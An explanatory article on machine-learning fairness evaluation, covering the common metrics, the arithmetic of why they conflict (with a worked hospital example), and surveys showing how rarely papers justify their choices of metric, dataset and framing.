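# How machine-learning fairness papers choose their metrics, datasets and problem framing, and how often they say why

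## What choices does a fairness evaluation make, and what would justify them?

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether computer systems that learn from data treat some groups of people worse than others. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use such systems to predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job, commit another crime or fall ill. Researchers usually run a system on a set of records about people and compare the results for groups such as women and men, using a number called a fairness metric. Similar questions arose in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces this history to the present.

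The modern literature grew rapidly after a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, answered that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were true. The two sides had chosen different metrics, and further analysis of the records could not settle which metric mattered.

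### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier uses known facts about a person to make a yes-or-no guess about a fact not yet known. Many classifiers compute a risk score and predict yes for everyone above a cut-off. Most fairness research concerns yes-or-no guesses. *How is fairness measured in practice?* (Putman, Lewis and Rudoler, 2026) surveyed 312 papers that tested prediction systems on real data, and 90.1% of them dealt with predictions of this kind.

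Once the truth comes out, each guess falls into one of four boxes, and the table of the four counts is the classifier's confusion matrix. True positives (TP) are people for whom the classifier said yes and yes was right. False positives (FP) got a yes that was wrong, false negatives (FN) got a no that was wrong, and true negatives (TN) got a no that was right. The rates that matter for fairness all come from these counts:

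- the base rate, p = (TP + FN) / everyone, is the share of people for whom yes is the right answer;
- the selection rate = (TP + FP) / everyone;
- the true positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN);
- the false positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN);
- the positive predictive value, PPV = TP / (TP + FP), is the share of yes answers that are right.

### Framing, dataset and metric

Anyone who wants to know whether a classifier is fair has to make three choices before computing anything.

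Problem framing covers what the system predicts, for whom, and which groups the researcher compares. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) catalogue the implicit choices it involves: the larger goal, the population, the actions open to the decision maker, and the outcome that stands in for the goal. Papers on pretrial risk usually reduce a judge's options to release or detention. A different framing would include text-message reminders of court dates, or money for transport and childcare. A metric computed on release and detention alone cannot show whether either option was acceptable. Framing also fixes the sensitive attribute, the characteristic, such as race, gender or age, across which the study measures fairness. Mitchell and colleagues note that which racial groups are salient varies by cultural context, so a framing made for one country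 may not work in another.

The researcher computes the metric on the people in the dataset, so the choice of dataset affects the result. Many papers reuse a benchmark, a public dataset on which researchers test and compare methods, such as the Broward County records. The way a dataset was collected affects whom it includes and what it measures. Courts can observe re-arrest before trial only among defendants whom a judge released, so records of re-arrest usually leave out everyone the judge detained. The records also count arrests, although the researcher wants to know about crimes, and police do not arrest every group at the same rate for the same conduct.

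The remaining choice is the metric. Putman and colleagues counted 144 mathematically distinct metrics in the 312 papers they reviewed, but a few dominate. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) found equal opportunity in eleven of 21 papers from 2023 and early 2024, demographic parity in ten, equalized odds in eight and predictive parity in three.

### Three common metrics

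In the formulas below, Ŷ is the classifier's guess (1 for yes), Y is the truth, and G is the person's group, A or B.

Demographic parity holds when the classifier selects both groups at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The formula for demographic parity does not include the true outcome Y. Someone who distrusts the recorded outcomes, or who thinks both groups have an equal claim to a benefit, has reason to leave Y out. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a company could satisfy demographic parity by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. They add that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups' base rates differ.

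Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as an alternative. It asks that the two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. Equal opportunity, which ranked first in Barr and colleagues' count, applies the same requirement only to people with y = 1. Both metrics reflect the perspective of the people being judged, who should have the same chance of a yes if their true outcomes are the same. Both also depend on Y being accurate, since error rates that are equal when measured against a faulty record may in fact be unequal.

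Predictive parity, the metric Northpointe relied on, turns the condition round. It asks that a yes be right equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in every group, suits someone who must act on a prediction and wants a yes to mean the same thing for everyone. A similar criterion for risk scores is calibration within groups, under which 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out positive, in every group. According to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, ordinary training often yields approximate calibration without special effort. A paper that reports calibration as its evidence of fairness may therefore have shown little more than that its model was trained competently.

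### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to pick patients for an extra care programme from two groups of 100 patients each. In group A, 50 patients need the care, and the classifier picks 40 of them and 10 who do not need it. In group B, 20 patients need the care, and the classifier picks 16 of them and 16 who do not need it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need care and picked (TP) | 40 | 16 |
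| Need care and missed (FN) | 10 | 4 |
| No need but picked (FP) | 10 | 16 |
| No need and left out (TN) | 40 | 64 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% |

The system satisfies equalized odds exactly, because in both groups it selects 80% of the patients who need care and 20% of those who do not. It fails demographic parity, because it selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B. It also fails predictive parity, because 80% of the patients selected from group A need care, compared with 50% of those selected from group B. A paper could call this system fair if it reported only equalized odds, or biased if it reported only predictive parity.

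Equalizing one metric between the groups makes another unequal. The hospital could raise group B's positive predictive value to 80% by picking only 4 patients who do not need care, instead of 16. Then 16 of its 20 picks in group B would need care, but the group's false positive rate would fall to 4 in 80, or 5%, against 20% in group A. The selection rates would also move further apart, to 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The hospital could instead reach demographic parity by picking 34 patients without need from group B alongside the 16 with need. Each group would then have 50 picks, but group B's false positive rate would rise to 42.5% and its positive predictive value would fall to 32%.

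### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict follows from arithmetic. In a group with base rate p, the true positives make up a share TPR·p of everyone, and the false positives make up a share FPR·(1 − p). The positive predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

For group A this gives 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 80%. For group B it gives 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%. Only p differs between the two calculations. Where need is rarer, the same 20% false positive rate applies to a larger share of the group, so false positives make up more of the people selected. If two groups have different base rates, and the classifier correctly selects some people and wrongly selects others, then equal error rates lead to unequal predictive values.

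Demographic parity also generally conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. The selection rate is the denominator of the formula, TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p), so under equalized odds the gap between two groups' selection rates equals (TPR − FPR) times the gap between their base rates. In the example that is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percentage points. The gap closes only if the base rates match or if TPR equals FPR, and a classifier with equal TPR and FPR selects people without regard to need.

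Chouldechova proved the clash between predictive parity and equal error rates by rearranging the PPV equation. In the Broward County records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that satisfied predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, similarly proved that no risk score can be calibrated within groups and also have equal averages across groups, among people who turn out positive and among people who turn out negative, unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. A yes-or-no classifier can also satisfy predictive parity and equal error rates together by making no false positives. If the hospital picked only those 40 and 16 patients who need care, both equalized odds and predictive parity would hold, although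 the system would still miss 14 others.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the size of the base-rate gap. If group B's base rate were 45% instead of 20%, with the same error rates, its positive predictive value would be about 77%, against 80% in group A, which many people would accept as close enough. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports tests on 18 real datasets in which many models were approximately fair by several of the conflicting metrics at once, and concludes that the theory often overstates the practical trade-off. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that a model can approximately meet all their conditions only where the data come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction. With gaps as large as the hospital's, evaluators must still choose between the metrics. Some approaches avoid the theorem by changing what must be equal. *Revisiting Fairness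 Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes one in which the designer requires the scores to be calibrated but requires equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that a study reporting a single metric can conceal the trade-off. Reporting more metrics therefore helps readers, but researchers still have to choose which ones. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a classifier can pass any finite checklist of metrics and still fail some further one as long as the two groups' data differ at all, even if their base rates are equal. Their theorem uses a very strict standard, under which any statistical difference between groups is a possible unfairness, and many of the failed metrics would be ones that nobody cares about. Deciding which ones people should care about requires an argument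 from outside the mathematics.

### What a reason looks like

In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett chart how much of one metric must be given up for another, but they say mathematics alone cannot settle whether a criterion suits a particular use. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a later chapter of the same textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, makes the same point and adds that researchers must choose a test using moral reasoning and knowledge of the domain, not for convenience.

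The care programme gives an example of such knowledge. If places are plentiful and an unneeded place does no harm, false positives hardly matter. The harm comes from missing sick patients, so equal opportunity is the natural metric. If a nurse has to visit everyone on the list, a positive predictive value of 50% for group B means that half the visits to that group are wasted. Staff may then start to ignore the system's picks from that group, which is a reason to look at predictive parity. Both arguments assume that the hospital knows who needs care.

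The records used in a fairness evaluation may not show who is ill. Suppose the hospital infers need from past spending, and 30 more patients in group B are ill but have spent little because they could not get to a doctor. The records still show 20 patients in need, and equalized odds still holds on paper. If the system picks these 30 at the same 20% rate as everyone else recorded as healthy, it catches 6 of them. With the 16 it caught before, it reaches 22 of the 50 patients who are ill, so the true positive rate in group B is 44%, where the paper would report 80%. Barr and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a US health-care algorithm predicted costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, and at a given risk score they were considerably sicker than white patients. None of the three metrics, computed against the cost records, would have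 measured illness. The error was in the framing, and justifying the metric could not have made up for failing to justify the choice of outcome.

### A four-step scale of justification

The reasons papers give for their choices can be sorted into four levels, from no reason to direct evidence. The levels follow the rules Putman and colleagues used to sort papers' reasons for their metrics, and they apply equally well to datasets and framings. The sentences in the table are invented, but each could appear in a paper about the care programme.

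| Step | What the paper offers | A sentence it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No reason | The choice alone | "We measure fairness with equalized odds." |
| 2. Appeal to prior use | Others used it, or it is popular, public or "real-world" | "We use equalized odds, one of the most common metrics in the literature." |
| 3. Argument that the choice fits the context | Reasoning about this use, without evidence | "We use equalized odds because a missed patient loses treatment and an unneeded place wastes it, and neither burden should fall mainly on one group." |
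| 4. Evidence that the choice fits the context | Data, documents or testimony about this use | "We use equalized odds because clinicians re-examined 400 patients and found our records of need equally accurate in both groups." |

The example at step 4 counts as evidence because equalized odds relies on the recorded outcome, and the re-examination checks that record. For a dataset, the equivalent would be comparing the people in the data with the people the system will judge. For a framing, it might be proof that spending tracks illness equally well in both groups. Such checks bear on measurement validity, which is whether a number measures what it is supposed to measure.

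The same choice can rank lower on the scale in one paper than in another. US employment regulators treat it as a sign of discrimination if an employer selects a protected group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. A paper on American hiring that uses this threshold and explains the rule gives a reason specific to its setting. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* observes that the ratio has since become a general convention in fairness research. A paper on medical images that adopts it because it is conventional is at step 2.

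The scale rates the reason a paper gives for a choice, not the choice itself. A careful team may have picked the right metric after months of discussion and cut the explanation to fit a page limit, while another may offer evidence that supports a poor choice. The scale does show whether a reader who doubts the choice has anything to examine. This matters because, as *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) warns, an arbitrary metric may create a false sense of security.

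### How researchers count reasons

Figures on how often papers justify their choices come from meta-research, which takes published papers as its data. Researchers first set a rule for which papers to include. Putman and colleagues searched three databases for papers from 2015 to March 2025, found 3,563 after removing duplicates and retractions, and narrowed them to 329 in three rounds of reading. They dropped 17 of these that reported no fairness analysis and coded the remaining 312, which means they read each paper and assigned it to categories under written rules. For example, a paper falls under "cited prior use" if it mentions earlier work with the same metric but offers no evidence that the metric is valid in its own case.

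Coders still need judgement to apply written rules. When a paper cites Hardt and colleagues next to the words "equalized odds", a coder has to decide whether the citation is an appeal to prior use or only credit for the definition. Putman and colleagues gave replication studies their own category, because a team that repeats an earlier analysis has a sound reason to copy its metric, and without that category a coder would have to file such papers under appeal to prior use. They also coded each paper's reason for its overall method of analysis separately from its reason for the metric. The standard for the method was broader, and naming an ethical theory or a law was enough to meet it, so a paper could count as justified on one and not the other.

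## Where does the claim that these choices are rarely justified come from?

The broadest version of this claim comes from *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research* (2024), by Chien, Bergman and six colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Google DeepMind and Google Research. They write that researchers "rarely justified their choice of fairness metrics, evaluation datasets, or even problem framing". None of the paper's many measurements counts justifications, although the sentence reads like a measured result.

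### What the study counted

Chien and colleagues started with the 2018 to 2022 proceedings of the two main academic conferences on fairness and ethics in computing, both of which began in 2018. These included 416 papers from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and 265 from the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). After removing abstracts and non-archival papers, they kept only papers that specify at least one formal definition of fairness and at least one decision process that uses a model. This left 139 papers, 87 from FAccT and 52 from AIES. The filter suits the question because a paper without a formal definition of fairness has no metric to justify.

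The team filled in 27 fields for each paper, such as the authors' countries, the dataset's name and origin, the sensitive attributes and the metric. Most of the papers reanalysed existing data, and few collected their own. The main results were these:

- 80.6% of papers had at least one author with a US affiliation.
- 72.6% of datasets came from the US. Germany was next, with 8.5%.
- 89.7% of papers gave no definition of the labels they used for sensitive attributes, such as "Black" or "young".
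- 15.9% acknowledged at least one limitation of their dataset.
- 1.4% did something about a limitation, for example by adding data or having an expert relabel it.

These percentages have different denominators, and the paper does not state all of them. The first is consistent with 112 of the 139 papers. The second corresponds to 77 datasets, which implies a total of about 106, although the sample contained 124 unique datasets. The other 18 or so may be synthetic or have no known country. No whole number of papers out of 139 comes to 89.7% or 15.9%, so converting those figures into numbers of papers would be guesswork.

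The 89.7% figure comes closest to measuring missing reasons, but defining a category is different from justifying its use. A paper can explain that "Black" means the category people ticked on a census form without explaining why it compares only Black and white people. A paper may also argue well for studying age discrimination without stating where "old" begins. In the sample, 20.6% of the studies of age did not define their age ranges.

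### No field for reasons

None of the 27 fields records whether a paper gives a reason for its metric, dataset or framing. The coders noted each metric's name and type, and each dataset's name, country, kind of data and subject area. They also graded some practices on a three-point scale (no acknowledgement, acknowledgement, acknowledgement and mitigation), but that scale concerns limitations.

The 15.9% figure measures how often papers acknowledge limitations, not how often they justify their choices. One paper on the hospital's care programme might explain that it uses the hospital's own records "because the system will run there" without acknowledging any limitation. Another might test its method on Adult, a popular file of US census records, and remark that the data are old without saying why it uses them. The rate of justification could therefore be higher or lower than 15.9%.

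The claim that these choices are rarely justified appears in what Chien and colleagues call a sociotechnical analysis, where they interpret their counts by drawing on their experience as fairness researchers and as members of marginalised communities. It is an impression they formed after extracting the metric and dataset from 139 papers, and they would probably have noticed if reasons were common. But "rarely" could mean 2% of papers or 20%. They also don't define a reason, so a reader cannot tell whether they would have counted an appeal to prior use (step 2 on the four-step scale), which may be the most that a great many papers offer.

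The checks on the coding were light. Before coding the full sample, team members independently coded two papers, compared the results and resolved disagreements. They report no figure for how often coders agreed. Such a figure would matter a great deal for a judgement such as "justified", though hardly at all for an author's country, which is printed on the first page.

The sample also covers only two conferences, both of which attract people who care about ethics. Chien and colleagues suggest looking next at general machine-learning conferences, preprint archives and journals. Papers there could give fewer reasons, because their authors think less about social context, or more, if medical reviewers ask for them. The sample includes nothing later than 2022, so it misses most fairness research on large language models. The preprint has a single version, from June 2024, lists no journal publication,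 and seems to have no later edition with added counts.

### How American are the authors and the data?

Chien and colleagues also argue that the field treats American choices as if they were valid everywhere. They start from where the field's authors and data come from, which several other teams have counted.

Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), examined whose data FAccT papers use. Their sample was 128 papers with data on people whose country they could establish. Van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023), in *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 200 papers from FAccT and CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. The 283 studies in those papers examine how people perceive algorithms, which is a different kind of research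 from testing a classifier.

Two newer counts are broader. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 tabular datasets for fairness research. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias, nearly all from 2015 to early 2026, from five academic databases, the FAccT proceedings and citation searches.

| Study | Sample | What the share refers to | US share |
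|---|---|---|---|
| Chien and colleagues | 139 FAccT and AIES papers, 2018–2022 | Papers with at least one US-based author | 80.6% |
| Chien and colleagues | The same papers | Datasets | 72.6% |
| Septiandri and colleagues | 128 FAccT papers, 2018–2022 | Papers whose data come only from people in the US | 63% |
| van Berkel and colleagues | CHI and FAccT papers, 1993–2022 | Studies with only US participants, among 180 with a known location | 53.9% |
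| Simson and colleagues | 44 tabular datasets | Datasets | 59.57% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 692 papers on AI bias | Papers with at least one US-based author | 56% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | The same papers | Papers with a US-based first author | 48.7% |

The US leads by a wide margin in every row, but its share depends heavily on what is counted. Septiandri and colleagues also report that 93.6% of individual participants in their sample were American, but they counted the people in a dataset again for each paper that used it. The 1,000 people in German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants that 13 papers used, became 13,000 participants. The large US census files far outweigh the other datasets under this rule, so the 93.6% mostly reflects the size and reuse of a few files. The 63% figure is a better guide to what a typical paper does.

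The rows are not independent either, because Septiandri and colleagues and Chien and colleagues drew on the same 416 FAccT papers. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. The most useful comparison is with the wider sample of Shrestha and colleagues, where the share of papers with at least one US-based author falls from 80.6% to 56%. Part of the drop probably comes from subject matter, since their sample includes health, recommender systems and language models. US-based researchers were first authors of 58.3% of their 319 papers on general fairness. They caution that their databases favour English-language and Northern publications, so research from elsewhere is probably undercounted.

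Van Berkel and colleagues could not determine where participants were located in 102 of the 283 studies. The share of all studies with only US participants could therefore be anywhere from about 34%, if none of those 102 were US-only, to about 70%, if all of them were.

Simson and colleagues list different versions of a dataset as separate entries in their corpus, and ten of the 44 entries are versions of one US census source. If each source counts once, ten of the 19 that contain real data are American, a little over half. Their tally by country adds up to 47 entries, but the corpus has only 44, so the decimals in 59.57% mean little.

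Reviews that use broader categories have similar findings. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), which reviewed the titles and abstracts of 1,570 papers, found that most came from the global North, though the number from the South was rising. For fairness research on health AI, Shrestha and colleagues quote a figure from *A scientometric analysis of fairness in health AI literature* (Alberto, Alberto and colleagues, 2024), which found that 82.2% of authors were in high-income countries.

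American data can enter a paper because researchers recruit people near them or because they download a public file. Van Berkel and colleagues found that 75.1% of the studies with a known location recruited in the first author's country. In the sample of Septiandri and colleagues, 90 of the 128 papers used public files, with no new data collection. A team in Seoul that tests its method on Florida court records has more to explain than an American team that surveys Americans, because the American team's data at least match its surroundings. Chien and colleagues recorded the authors' countries and the dataset's country for each paper, but they report only the totals for each, not how often the two differ.

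### From American data to choices valid everywhere

Chien and colleagues argue that fairness research assumes "global fungibility", meaning that a choice made for one society can stand in for a choice made for any other. They point out that the authors and data are mostly American, and that the labels follow American categories. Race usually appears as a Black/white pair, and age is often split at 25 or 65, cut-offs that they connect to US law on adulthood, dependence and retirement. They say that papers adopt these labels, along with their metrics and datasets, without explaining them or stating where they stop applying.

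The last step is to infer what authors believe from what they don't say. Authors who test a Florida risk score on Florida defendants and compare Black with white people need not assume that the same categories apply in Brazil. The American categories are right for their paper, even if they don't say so. To show that authors assume more, a study would have to record where they claim their results apply, and none of the 27 fields records this.

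The evidence from labels is also less clear than it seems. Simson and colleagues list a version of German Credit that appears to split its sensitive attribute at 25 years, so some papers may have taken that cut-off from a German file rather than American law. Chien and colleagues note in a footnote that research from Germany, the UK and Australia was just as unlikely to state its geographic limits. This suggests that the main research centres share the habit, and that the US is most visible because it is the largest.

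Evidence from outside the sample gives the step some support. Chien and colleagues cite research on how often article titles name the country studied, and *Revisiting North-South disparities in naming practices* (2025) extends such research to 11.9 million articles in six social science and humanities fields. Articles about China were between 1.8 and 2.7 times as likely as articles about the US to name the country in the title. Van Berkel and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis with a similar result for CHI papers. American settings do seem to be treated as the default. But titles are short, and a paper that leaves the country out of its title may still name it in the abstract.

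The 102 studies without a location are better evidence, because readers have no way to limit their results to a place. Datasets have the same problem, and nobody can argue that a dataset fits a setting without knowing where it came from. When Septiandri and colleagues wrote to 42 dataset owners for missing details, 19 replied, and for nine of those datasets they still could not establish a country.

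In a neighbouring field, *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity* reviews 166 publications and records the intended audience of each. It classes 116 as American by the first author's institution and 139 as written for a general or global audience. Only 27 had a narrower audience, so at least 89 of the 116 American publications addressed a general or global one. This is the pattern that Chien and colleagues describe, but here the scope was recorded rather than inferred. Guidelines aim to be general by nature, though, while an experiment on one dataset does not have to.

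Even when authors assume that a choice applies elsewhere, the assumption might be harmless. Shrestha and colleagues make the same kind of inference about concentration in the field, and they state that their data do not directly establish that concentration makes methods generalise less well. Establishing this would take evidence from other countries, which counts of authors and datasets do not provide.

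The inference from silence is most convincing for papers that propose a method. A researcher who tests a new way to make classifiers fairer on Adult and COMPAS is offering it to anyone who has a classifier. The claim extends beyond the United States even if the paper never mentions geography, but all the empirical evidence for it comes from two American datasets. Methods of this kind are common in the sample of Chien and colleagues, where most papers reanalysed existing data and the technique used most often was to change the learning algorithm itself. An audit of one American system involves no such general claim, and a count that pooled the two kinds of paper would hide this difference.

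## How often do papers justify their fairness metrics?

Putman and colleagues recorded the reason that each of 312 papers gave for its fairness metric. Of these, 235 (75.3%) justified their metric only by citing earlier work that had used it, and 15 (4.8%) gave evidence that the metric was valid for their purpose.

### Which papers the survey covers

Putman and colleagues searched the ACM Digital Library, Scopus, and Computers and Applied Sciences Complete. Of the 3,563 articles they found, 631 passed a reading of titles and abstracts, 378 a skim of the full text and 329 a full reading. They then dropped 17 of these, most of which had got through because the inclusion rules accepted a definition of either bias or fairness. These articles discussed fairness, but the "bias" they measured was the gap between an algorithm's average prediction and the true average.

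The resulting sample has 312 articles. More than 90% date from 2021 or later, and over two thirds come from journals. The articles cover health care, criminal justice, education, hiring and social work. Of these, 152 propose something new, such as an algorithm or a way to measure fairness. Another 105 mainly evaluate fairness, 40 study fairness methods themselves, and 15 include fairness as a secondary check.

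The searches left out some research. Each one required a word beginning with "bias" in the title, abstract or keywords, so articles that used only the term "fair classification" would not appear. The team searched Scopus only for journal articles, so conference papers had to come from the other two databases. Large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML do not publish with the ACM, so the survey probably missed most of their papers, including many that propose new fairness methods.

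### The reasons authors gave

Placed on the four-step scale, the authors' reasons for their metrics divide as follows:

| Reason for the metric | Step on the scale | Papers | Share of 312 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (by subtraction) | 1 | 19 | 6.1% |
| Cited prior use | 2 | 235 | 75.3% |
| Plausible argument without evidence | 3 | 32 | 10.3% |
| Evidence of validity | 4 | 15 | 4.8% |
| Replication of an earlier study | – | 11 | 3.5% |

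Putman and colleagues list only the last four categories, which add up to 293 papers. The other 19 presumably gave no reason, because the coding rules include a "none" category that the published table omits. Steps 3 and 4 together contain 47 papers, so about 15% of the 312 papers gave a reason that might be specific to the use they were studying.

That 15% could be too high, because any explanation without evidence counts as a plausible argument. An author who chose demographic parity because it is easy to compute might qualify, although ease has nothing to do with whether the metric fits the problem. The 15% could also be too low, because a paper that cites prior use and also argues for its metric without evidence meets the rules for both "cited prior use" and "plausible argument". Putman and colleagues do not state which category takes precedence. If it was prior use, some papers with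 real arguments are among the 235.

Most papers (265, or 85%) explained what their metric computes, but only 15% argued for choosing it. Of the 265, 178 gave both a formula and an interpretation in words, 77 gave only the words, and 10 gave only the formula. A typical paper explains how to calculate equalized odds and cites earlier papers that used it, but doesn't explain why equal error rates are the right standard for the loan, diagnosis or school place in question.

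Putman and colleagues praise two exceptions. A 2023 study by Gerchick and colleagues closely examined how an algorithm that predicts the risk of child neglect might be unjust in that setting. Imai and colleagues developed a fairness measure specifically for the pretrial risk assessments used in US courts. Authors who propose a new metric, as in 28 of the papers, cannot cite prior use to justify it. Those papers may account for some of the 47 with an argument or evidence, but the survey does not report the overlap.

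### Why the same survey yields 97.8% and 4.8%

Putman and colleagues also report that 305 of the 312 papers (97.8%) gave some justification for their fairness analysis. That figure and the 4.8% could be used to support opposite conclusions about how well the field explains itself. The gap between them comes partly from a difference in what was being justified, but mostly from a difference in what counted as a reason.

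The 97.8% concerns the overall method of analysis, which Putman and colleagues called "justified" if the authors did at least one of the following:

- named a specific ethical, philosophical or theoretical framework;
- gave evidence that the method was valid in their context;
- consulted people affected by the algorithm to confirm that the method was appropriate;
- cited a specific law or legal standard that they were testing against;
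- cited earlier analyses in order to replicate them.

They called a paper's choice of metric "partially justified" if the paper gave evidence that was not specific to its context, cited earlier analyses without explaining the connection, or alluded to a theory without support.

By these rules, 118 papers (37.8%) justified their method, 187 (59.9%) partially justified it, and seven (2.2%) gave no justification. The 97.8% figure combines the first two groups, a total of 305 papers. Just over half of these, 155 papers from the partially justified group, only cited earlier analyses. Of the 118 that justified their method, 48 gave context-specific evidence, 43 named a framework, 14 cited a law or policy, and 14 were replications.

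Applying one standard to both choices removes most of the puzzle:

| Standard | Method of analysis | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason, including a citation of prior use | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| Evidence that the choice is valid in context | 15.4% | 4.8% |

The rows differ by about 80 to 90 percentage points. The columns differ by four points in the top row and about eleven in the bottom row. A paper on the hospital's care programme might state, "Following earlier studies, we compare error rates across groups using equalized odds." With a citation, this sentence would put the paper among the 97.8% but not the 4.8%.

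The 37.8% lies between the extremes, but it includes papers that named a framework without showing that their metric expresses it. For example, an author can cite John Rawls, the philosopher who argued that inequalities should benefit the worst off, and then compute demographic parity, which measures only whether selection rates are equal. The 4.8% and the 15% are the relevant figures for metrics.

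### What authors choose, and whom they consult

The papers used 144 metrics a total of 989 times. The median paper used three, and 143 papers (45.8%) used two or fewer. Sixty of the metrics come from the confusion matrix, and these account for 787 uses (79.6%), or about 13 each on average. The other 84 metrics account for 202 uses, an average of fewer than three each.

The relevance of some less common metrics is plain from what they measure. About a tenth of the 144 are each specific to one domain, such as the difference between groups in how long patients wait for care, or in how accurately a system detects a driver's blinks on video. A longer wait is itself a burden, but a difference in false positive rates needs more explanation because it burdens people only through what happens after a false positive.

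More than four fifths of the papers equated fairness with the absence of a difference between groups. Putman and colleagues do not think this is always wrong, but they doubt that it suits every context where researchers use it. They point to authors who note that no single definition of fairness fits every case and then adopt one without giving a reason, as if all definitions were equally good. They argue that the lack of a universal definition gives authors more need to justify their choice. Authors could reply that they chose common metrics so that readers could compare a new method with older ones, and 275 of the 312 papers do compare algorithms with other algorithms. That reply would count as prior use under the coding rules, and whether it is good enough depends on what the paper claims.

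Only two papers involved people affected by the algorithm in the fairness analysis, and in both cases these were people who apply it. No paper reported consulting people the algorithm judges, such as patients, defendants or job applicants. A researcher who tests a method on old, anonymous records may have nobody to ask, but that excuse is weaker for the 105 papers whose main purpose was to evaluate fairness.

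### How firm the figures are

The denominator should exclude 52 of the 312 papers, which contain no fairness analysis, only suggestions for how the work might extend to fairness. It seems harsh to expect a justification for a fairness metric in those papers. Putman and colleagues do not report reasons separately for the other 260, but the totals set limits. The share with evidence would be at most 5.8%, up from 4.8%, if all 15 papers with evidence are among the 260. The share with either an argument or evidence is at most 18.1% (47 of 260). The share that only cite prior use is between 70.4% and 90.4%, depending on how many of those 235 papers are among the 52. Evidence is therefore still rare after the correction, but the size of the largest category is uncertain.

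Putman and colleagues do not state how many people coded the papers or how often two coders agreed. This matters because telling a citation from an argument takes judgement. If a second coder moved 24 of the 235 prior-use papers, about one in ten, into "plausible argument", the share with an argument or evidence would rise from 15.1% to 22.8%. Moving 15 papers into the evidence category would double its share, to 9.6%. Justification would still be uncommon in either case, but a difference of a few points between this survey and another would mean little.

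The survey by Putman and colleagues does not appear to have been published in a journal. Ontario Tech University's repository lists it as a working paper dated 27 January 2026. It contains a few small errors. The subcategories of "justified" add up to 119 instead of 118, those of "partially justified" add up to 186 instead of 187, and one sentence gives 8,989 metric uses where the table has 989. None of these affects the main percentages.

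### Evidence from medicine and software engineering

Citing earlier work may be enough to justify a metric if that work showed the metric suits the kind of decision being studied, such as decisions about hospital care. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) examined the support for 63 fairness metrics, collected from 42 papers, that are relevant to models predicting a patient's illness or outcome. Researchers had defined only 19 of them specifically for health care, and had often tested the metrics on problems such as credit scoring or reoffending. Matos and colleagues concluded that metrics often lack a clear definition, a justified use or enough empirical testing.

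Matos and colleagues advise against equalized odds, a standard choice elsewhere, because it combines two error rates and makes the result harder to interpret. They recommend comparing the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) between groups. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not. Only one of the 63 metrics measures clinical utility, which means weighing the good done by treating sick patients against the harm of treating healthy ones. Matos and colleagues did not extensively examine how papers apply these metrics. Their review suggests that many citations of prior use lead to weak support, but it doesn't show how many.

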